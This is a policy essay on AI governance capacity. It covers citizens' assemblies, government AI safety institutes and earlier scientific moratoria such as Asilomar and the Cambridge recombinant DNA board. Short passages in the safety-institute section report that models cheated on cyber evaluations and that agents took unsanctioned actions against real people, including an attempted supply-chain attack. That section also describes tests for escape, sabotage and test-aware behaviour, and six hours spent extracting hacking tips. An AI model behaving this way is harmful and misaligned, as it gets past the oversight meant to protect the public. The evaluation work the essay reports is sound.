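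Few countries have more experience of holding citizens' assemblies than Ireland. Since 2016, Irish assemblies of around 100 people have considered abortion, gender equality, biodiversity and drugs. The parliamentary resolution that established the first assembly required the government to respond to every recommendation. Its members voted on abortion in April 2017, a parliamentary committee studied their advice, and in May 2018 the electorate repealed the constitutional ban by about two to one. The repeal vote came a year and a half after the assembly's first weekend on abortion, a question Irish politicians had avoided for decades.

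Ireland therefore has the procedure, the experience and a recommendation from its own legislators, but, as with the British bill on frontier AI, the government has not decided to act. Ministers may have had reasonable grounds for putting other matters first, but those grounds would also apply during a pause.

Extra time could still help an assembly that had already begun, because new models would otherwise make its briefings out of date. Some judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, do not go out of date with each new model, so an assembly could make them before any pause. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* divides an assembly's possible tasks into four. It argues that assemblies are well suited to setting out a society's values and the risks it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing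 a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials have to choose the response, but an assembly that met beforehand could have set the limits within which they act.

### Plans for a global assembly

An Irish assembly could advise on schools and hospitals, but it couldn't set the pace of companies that train their models in the United States and China. Supporters of a global assembly have wanted to fill this gap for several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) argued for using lotteries in AI governance. In early 2024, Landemore hoped that a permanent global citizens' assembly, due to launch at a UN summit that September, would work on climate and AI. But *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025)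 reported that it would start with climate.

In an August 2026 essay, Landemore writes that with a few years available, she would hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible and finish with a global one. Because she accepts that there may no longer be that much time, she proposes three stages that run at different speeds. AI companies would first consult their users around the world and produce a draft statement of principles within months. Online discussions among citizens would then test and correct the draft. If time allowed, national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a concluding global assembly convened by the UN would amend or replace it.

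Few plans are this exact about what more time would allow. A longer pause would leave room for the slower and more legitimate stages. But more than three years have passed since the 2023 article, which would have been enough time for the whole programme. Landemore herself writes that the machinery for the last stage exists but lacks a mandate.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the foundation behind the global assembly. The executive summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that without public participation, decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. The campaign launched its white paper in Geneva in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue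 on AI Governance. By September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. This work is useful preparation, but it doesn't oblige any government to act.

#### The stag hunt

On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a global assembly on that question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from two linked races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending that race would remove their best excuse.

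Landemore and Tang think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only because he no longer trusts the others to stay. In Landemore and Tang's version, the stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

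The upper half of this table repeats Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs for the race. The lower half changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 2, because a lead in unsafe AI is worth less than a shared slowdown.

| Game and own choice | Other side paces | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: pace | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: pace | 3 | 0 |
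| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a country that thinks its rival will pace with probability *p* expects a payoff of 3*p* from pacing and 2 from racing, so it should pace if *p* is above two-thirds. Its decision therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Cooperation is harder with more players. If five rivals all have to hold back and each is 90% likely to do so independently, the chance that they all do is only 59%, which is below two-thirds, so racing is the better choice.

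Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, which could provide some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

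#### Authority

An assembly could help the parties in the stag hunt agree on a common pace, which they must do before they can keep to it. Randomly selected citizens have a better claim to choose an acceptable level of risk than the companies that profit from it. But each party also needs to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement, which means finding out what AI laboratories are training. Assemblies are badly placed to make that kind of technical diagnosis, so the citizens would have to rely on inspectors. The Chinese and US governments would need to trust those inspectors before they could trust the assembly.

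It also couldn't compel anyone. In her August essay, Landemore compares a global constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades. That is a long time given the danger she describes. She expects states that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips and diplomatic credibility. But other states would have to impose these penalties, and the United States is home to the companies that design most of the advanced chips, so it is more likely to restrict other countries' supply than to lose its own.

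A week before the joint proposal, Tang (2026) made a related point in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, arguing that voluntary pledges fail without shared rules. Tang's model was the Montreal Protocol, a treaty among governments that set dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. An assembly might help bring about such a treaty, but it can't replace one.

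#### Legitimacy

A representative global assembly of 1,000 people would include about 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The other 790 or so would vote on how fast companies in those two countries may develop AI. People in other countries have a good claim to a say, since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. But many American voters would probably see the assembly as foreigners restraining American industry, and Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government in public.

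Landemore concedes that her faster online consultation would have limited legitimacy because it would reach only people who use AI. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. The comparison only partly supports her, because those constitutions came from bodies that could put them into force.

A different criticism applies to assemblies of any size. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. An assembly changes only its members' minds. In Ireland, a referendum campaign followed the assembly on abortion and gave the whole electorate a reason to consider the subject. The result had the authority of a national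 vote, but no comparable vote exists for the world.

#### States that ignore it

Governments could ignore an assembly rather than attack it. Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump's adviser David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. In November, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reported that Trump had said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

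These statements cast doubt on the stag-hunt reasoning's assumption that no player really prefers the hare. If the American government values a lead in AI more than a shared slowdown, it is in the prisoner's dilemma shown in the upper half of the table, and no witness could persuade it to slow down. The statements don't prove this, since a government that wanted a mutual slowdown but distrusted its rival might also talk about winning. A verified offer from China would show which is the case, but an assembly's verdict would not, because it is evidence of what a sample of humanity wants and reveals very little about what Beijing will do.

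Lotteries can have more force inside one country, where a government can attach consequences to the result. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates, and companies would have to train a model on one of the three to win federal contracts that require it. Companies could refuse, but most would not want to lose the business. The council would decide how models behave, not how fast they improve. The government could also ask it which test results should stop a release. Cambridge, Massachusetts did something similar in 1976, when it asked a board of residents to judge the safety of genetic research (Observer, *When the Future Came to City Hall*, 2026). The federal government could set up such a council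 while AI development continues, so that it would be ready to advise if a pause began.

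## The growth of government AI safety institutes

A citizens' assembly can decide how much risk from AI it would accept, but it needs others to assess that risk. Since 2023, several governments have set up safety institutes to do this. These public bodies test frontier AI systems and advise government on the results. They grew while AI development continued, so their history is useful evidence on whether time builds governance capacity.

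### Four parts of governance capacity

Governance capacity for AI consists of expertise, access, legal authority and the power to act on findings. A city's restaurant inspectors have all four: they can recognize a dangerous kitchen, get into it, enter legally when the owner objects, and close the restaurant. For AI, expertise means having staff who can test a frontier model and understand the results. Access means getting hold of the model, preferably before its release. Legal authority is the right to demand models, documents and answers from an unwilling company. Power to act on findings is the ability to make the company fix, delay or withdraw the model.

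A government can have some of these parts without the others. Money mostly buys expertise, but the right to inspect requires a law, and passing one doesn't by itself provide people who know what to look for.

### The UK institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a meeting at Downing Street in May 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. His government had already set aside £100 million that spring for a taskforce on AI models, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak announced that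 the taskforce would become the permanent AI Safety Institute.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, hired quickly. Its progress reports recorded 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. It now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. This includes Isambard-AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described in advance as one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, which is nearly two years of funding at the present rate.

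In 2023 the institute had almost no tests of its own. It published its first technical results in May 2024, covering hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. Much of its early work involved asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. These tests gave limited information about what a model could do, because a model that answers questions about hacking correctly may still be unable to break into a computer system.

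By 2026 the institute could test models on complete simulated cyberattacks. In one simulation, breaking into a corporate network takes 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute also tests whether models can escape from a sealed test environment, whether they would sabotage safety research, and whether they behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments published in *Science*, its researchers measured how chatbots change people's political opinions.

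Repeated testing also lets the institute compare generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they first completed cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. Models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above 40%. Without its own testers, the government would have to rely on the companies for figures like these.

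The institutes' access to models has always depended on the companies' consent. Developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that a parliamentary committee later found that the UK institute couldn't get some of those models. Access then improved, and the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But companies still don't tell the institute how they train their leading models.

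The institute has no regulatory power but does have influence. Its testers have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they examined, and took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. They give their results to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

### The US center

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute the same week as the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models.

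The institute's director left in February 2025, after President Trump returned to office. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies but shifted its focus to national security, foreign models and the competitiveness of American industry. It continued its technical work with its British counterpart, and in July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

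In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's.

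But the United States has far more power to act than Britain, because the companies are on its territory. In 2026 the government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That power belongs to other parts of the executive branch, not to the small body that tests models. No statute says what test result should lead officials to use it, and the public can see little connection between the body's work and decisions to stop a release.

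### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 to apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff and had hired over 125 by 2025. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the total isn't comparable with the UK institute's count of technical staff.

The office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can issue binding requests for information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and accept binding commitments from them, according to Luxembourg's industry federation (FEDIL, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Act also allows the Commission to require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

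On paper, this gives the office more legal authority than any other body described here, but the powers are only four months old. Their effectiveness will depend on expertise, because a company can answer a poorly framed question truthfully and reveal very little. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations, which should help if the office struggles to recruit its own.

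### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the network

Japan opened a safety institute in February 2024 inside the government agency that promotes information technology. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute that May, and South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research body. All three develop tests and guidance. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a statutory basis, which makes it harder to abolish, but the Act doesn't let the institute halt a model.

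Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with bodies similar to Britain's. Many belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Originally a network of "AI Safety Institutes", it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025, members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue working out best practice. Several also use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, which saves new institutes from writing their own. Membership in the network does not entitle an institute to access any company's model.

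| Body | Expertise | Access to models | Legal authority | Power to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | By agreement, often before release | None | None, though companies often fix what it finds |
| US center | About $10 million a year | By agreement, often before release | None of its own | None of its own, but the executive branch can block releases |
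| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, many not technical | Can order an evaluation | Binding requests for information | Fines, required fixes, withdrawal from the EU market |
| Japan, Singapore and South Korea | Research teams | By agreement | Little or none | None |

The UK institute has the strongest record of published testing, and the EU office has the strongest legal powers. A British minister would need an act of parliament to get similar powers. The European Commission already has the legislation it needs, but it needs more staff like those at the UK institute.

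### Capacity compared with the task

An institute can grow every year and still fall behind. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told the New York Times that the speed of AI relative to governments keeps her up at night. Her institute's position depends on how fast its capacity grows and on how fast the work of testing grows. The comparison can be written as a capacity-to-task ratio:

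*R* = (*S* × *a*) / (*N* × *w*)

*S* is the number of technical staff, *a* the amount of testing each can do, *N* the number of models that need testing, and *w* the work needed to test one properly. If *R* rises, the institute is catching up.

Between May 2024 and May 2026, the UK institute's technical staff grew from about 30 to about 100, so *S* rose by a factor of 3.3. The other three quantities are harder to find. If better software doubled *a* and *N* also doubled, the two changes cancel out and *w* is the only unknown left. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubled six times over those two years at the four-month doubling rate. The table assumes that each doubling adds a fixed percentage to the work of testing a model.

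| Extra work per doubling (assumed) | Work per model after six doublings | *R* in 2026 if it was 1 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 1.9 |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 1.0 |
| 35% | 6.1 times | 0.55 |
| 50% | 11.4 times | 0.3 |

The institute therefore kept up only if each doubling of the horizon added less than about 22% to the work. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead of every four, the break-even point would be about 42%.

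Nobody has measured the true percentage, but there are several reasons to think *w* has risen. Longer tasks take more computing to test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The same month, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A tester who suspects cheating has to check how the model got its result as well as whether it succeeded.

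Testing has also become dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff traced an attempted software supply-chain attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the institute then had to strengthen the security of its test environment. Some new tools reduce the work of testing. For example, one automatically stops a test once the result is clear, and another helps staff find the parts of an agent's record that deserve attention.

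*N* may well have grown by more than the assumed factor of two. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025. Each plan contains claims that an outsider might check. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, add to what there is to check. The UK institute found that the leading ones trailed the best closed models on hacking tests by 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Testers therefore have less time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it reaches a model that nobody can withdraw.

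The companies' wealth has grown much faster than the institute's funding. The taskforce's initial £100 million was equal to about 3% of Anthropic's valuation at the start of 2023, which was about $4 billion. The £360 million that the government had committed by May 2026 was equal to about 0.05% of Anthropic's valuation at that time, which was approaching $900 billion. Valuations reflect investors' expectations and don't measure how much testing is needed, but wealthy companies can outbid the institute for staff. Below the senior leadership, the institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and many of its employees gave up compensation packages worth millions.

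If a pause stopped frontier models from changing while the institute kept growing at its recent rate, *R* would rise by about 80% in a year. This is one of the better arguments that extra time builds capacity, because the benefit follows almost automatically as long as the institute keeps its staff and access.

### How governments lose capacity

The UK institute's access to new models is not guaranteed. In September 2026, five months after it had tested Mythos, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official who said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra before release.

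Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Little could go wrong in that time, but the institute could do nothing to shorten the gap, despite having £66 million a year and technical staff. The companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators might not have helped either, because the request came from the companies' own government.

An institute's mission can also change. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the institute's turn towards defence and pointed to its partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory.

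Renaming the British institute changed less than critics feared. The institute had tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks since its first publication, and after the renaming it funded 60 alignment projects. The American institute was renamed four months later and changed more, because a new administration also altered its purpose. An institute created by ministers is exposed to such changes at every election, and a long pause would probably include at least one election.

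Staff leave too. Some of the UK institute's employees describe their work as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay. If technical staff stayed for three years on average, the institute would have to hire about 33 a year to keep 100. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote as the institute's director that he had joined only a few months earlier. He was still its interim director in May 2026, but Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September.

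Institutes can also lose capacity without anyone deciding to cut it, because their tests go out of date. A set of questions that separated good models from bad ones in 2024 can't do so once every model answers all of them correctly. A pause would largely prevent this loss, but not the losses caused by elections or salaries. It might also make budget cuts easier, since a finance minister could reasonably ask why the government needs 100 testers when no company is releasing a new model.

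### Whether time built the capacity

Supporters of a pause can point to the UK institute as proof that governments use time well. It started with a handful of people in 2023, and by 2026 it could test a model on a 32-step simulated attack. Some of this could not have happened in a few months, because researchers had to invent the tests, find their flaws and replace them, and they needed two years to compare models over that period. Trust between the institute and the companies presumably also grew as they worked together repeatedly.

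The American institute is the difficulty for this account. It began in the same month, spoke the same language, had many of the world's leading AI researchers living nearby and tested some of the same models. Three years later it has about an eighth of the British budget. Time was equal in the two countries, so it can't explain the difference. Money and political support can. The British government gave its taskforce £100 million before it had produced anything, two prime ministers from different parties then increased the funding, and a third has promised more. (The comparison flatters Britain somewhat, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also employ people who can test AI, and their work is mostly secret.)

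The speed of early hiring supports the same conclusion. The UK institute had more than 30 technical staff about a year after the taskforce began. A country willing to pay for basic expertise could probably have it within 12 to 18 months, though one without Britain's universities and AI companies might need longer.

Britain also acted partly because AI was progressing rapidly. Sunak created the institute after AI executives told him that the technology was moving faster than they had expected. The promise of £120 million in October 2026 followed a series of security incidents during AI tests. If companies had paused in early 2023, the institute might have had an easier task, but Sunak would have had less reason to create it. Because the institutes already exist, the risk that a pause now would weaken the reason to create one matters more to countries that have not yet done so.

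The four parts of capacity also take different amounts of time to build. Expertise takes years to develop fully. Access can change in a day, as it did in September 2026. Legal authority and the power to act depend on how quickly a legislature moves, and the UK has had testers for three years without passing a law for them to use. Extra time is therefore most valuable for expertise, but that is also the part Britain has made the most progress on without a pause in AI development.

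### Knowledge without control

Many critics think that testing bodies like Britain's add knowledge but no control. If the British institute found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company disagreed, the company could release it anyway. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a statutory right to see models, compulsory incident reports and any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee of MPs praised the institute but noted that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when government and company assessments of safety differ.

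Testing without control could make matters worse if it reassures people. A company can truthfully advertise that a government institute examined its model, and customers may assume that the institute approved it. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Secrecy is sensible for instructions for making anthrax, but it leaves citizens and most legislators to deliberate without some of the best evidence their government has.

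The reply is that legislatures need to know what models can do before they regulate them, or they will regulate the wrong things. Amodei made this objection to the laws proposed in 2023. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's published results as a shared evidence base and a way to improve public understanding. Companies may also be more open with researchers who cannot fine them. De Zoete attributed the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers, which might not survive if his staff became inspectors.

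Both sides are partly right, because the missing powers don't all depend on the same knowledge. A power to stop a release needs a threshold, such as how much help with a weapon is too much. The first gap the committee identified was that Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Testers can help to decide this, and a citizens' assembly could too. But a right to see a model before release requires no threshold or further science. Parliament could have granted it in 2024, when MPs first complained that companies were refusing access.

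The government has so far preferred to wait. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the answer, which was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That December, an MP in the debate published as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) asked for a stronger statutory remit and regretted that no AI bill was coming that session. A law would solve only part of the problem, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a company might decide the British market was not worth the trouble. The EU's larger market gives its AI Office a stronger position.

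On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*; quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could come to outpace people's ability to oversee and control it.

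Their letter had an immediate political effect. Burnham cited it to a committee of MPs the next day, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In early 2023, there was no public body of this kind to give ministers such a warning. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and they remain free to decline both.

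## What earlier moratoria and company pauses were used for

No government has paused frontier AI across the whole industry, so the closest evidence on how people use a pause comes from other technologies. Scientists and governments have halted genetic experiments, virus research and genetically modified crops, usually saying they needed time to agree on rules. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own training.

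### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They often copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and make people ill. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and the group wrote an open letter, published in *Science* that July, asking researchers to put off the experiments that worried the group most. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that the moratorium was "universally observed".

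In the letter, the scientists also set out what should happen during the halt. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Both happened on time. About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The halt had lasted seven months, and the scientists had decided both when to begin it and when to end it.

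Official rules took longer. According to the NIH, its committee held several open meetings and wrote half a dozen drafts before recommending guidelines in December 1975. The director then consulted a wider group, including specialists in law and ethics, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Research had therefore resumed sixteen months before the government had rules for it. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) confirms that the guidelines governed only NIH-supported work.

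Asilomar moved quickly partly because most of the people deciding belonged to one profession. According to *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019), scholars have long criticised it for the same reason, as insular self-regulation. At a public hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council was about to reopen the question, the MIT biologist Jonathan King compared the resulting guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry.

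### The Cambridge board

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at containment level P3, the second-strictest of four, with controlled access and air pressure that keeps microbes from drifting out. In June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story on the plan. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called hearings that ran past midnight on two days.

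The councillors knew little about genetics and said so. One of them, David Clem, decided that he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how scientists had arrived at the guidelines. He objected that people with an interest in an activity should not be the ones regulating it. Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for at least two years. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, replied that this would stop virtually every experiment in his department, including ones that nobody had ever called dangerous. (The exchanges are in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025).)

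On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a milder measure, a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of left-wing scientists who opposed the research. Some later accounts say that the council halted all recombinant DNA work. The group's version is probably right, because the group complained at the time that the less restricted experiments were continuing.

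The council also voted for a review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because they disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He chose nine residents from different parts of the city, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. Sullivan picked them himself, so the board was not a random sample like a modern citizens' assembly.

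The board's main question was whether research at level P3 might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. Members met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours on the work. According to Cambridge Day, they ran the proceedings like a jury, with arguments from both sides.

Three months was too short, so in late September the council unanimously added another three, after the board and the university scientists had agreed on the extension (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). The board finished its report on 21 December and presented it in early January. The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Vellucci wanted another 90 days of moratorium, but the council agreed to only 30 (Dalton,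 *DNA, Eventually*). On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's recommendations nine to none, with Vellucci voting in favour under protest.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the advice law. P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory, and experiments requiring stricter containment were illegal. Institutions had to train their staff, test whether altered organisms resisted common antibiotics, and try to detect escaped bacteria in the intestines of laboratory workers. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee could inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close them down. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also applied to privately funded laboratories.

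Cambridge took seven months to get from the first vote to the ordinance, one month longer than the AI pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed by the board, though he thought one of the extra precautions was excessive.

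This is a better result than most of the AI assemblies have had, but the moratorium may not have added much time. Harvard's laboratory would not have been ready until May or June 1977 anyway, so the moratorium mainly affected MIT, which already had some P3 laboratories. The board could have studied the same documents while Harvard prepared its laboratory. The moratorium probably mattered more because it gave the universities a reason to help the board finish. They needed the board's answer before they could start, and the council had to vote again each time the moratorium ran out.

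The board was also able to finish because it left a great deal out. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the board's report set aside the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as beyond its task. Members did not try to settle whether people should redesign living things or who should profit, so the residents who cared most about those questions had no answer after seven months.

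Cambridge then nearly lost its oversight system. By the spring of 1979, so many members had left the Biohazards Committee that its chair thought it could no longer enforce anything. A 1978 ordinance had also accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, a mistake discovered when the biotechnology firm Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory in the city. The council recalled the review board in November 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*) and passed a revised ordinance the following April.

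Biogen chose Cambridge despite its stricter rules. One of its executives wrote that there "the battle […] has been fought", whereas the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Neighboring Somerville had never held the debate, and its residents' hostility led another firm, the Genetics Institute, to give up on a site there. A public decision can therefore benefit the companies it restrains, if they expect it to last.

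Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none passed. According to The Harvard Crimson, Harvard wanted federal standards largely because of its friction with Cambridge. But other scientists lobbied against strict laws, and experiments with weakened bacteria made the risks look smaller. Science for the People had called for a national moratorium until the country had democratic procedures for deciding, a fresh assessment of the risks and safer alternative techniques. Without a moratorium, research continued under the NIH guidelines whether or not Congress acted. The guidelines became so much looser that Harvard never used its laboratory for the research it had fought over.

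### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to learn what would make them more dangerous. In 2011 two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to transmit among mammals. The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. Agencies could grant exceptions for urgent work on public health or national security.

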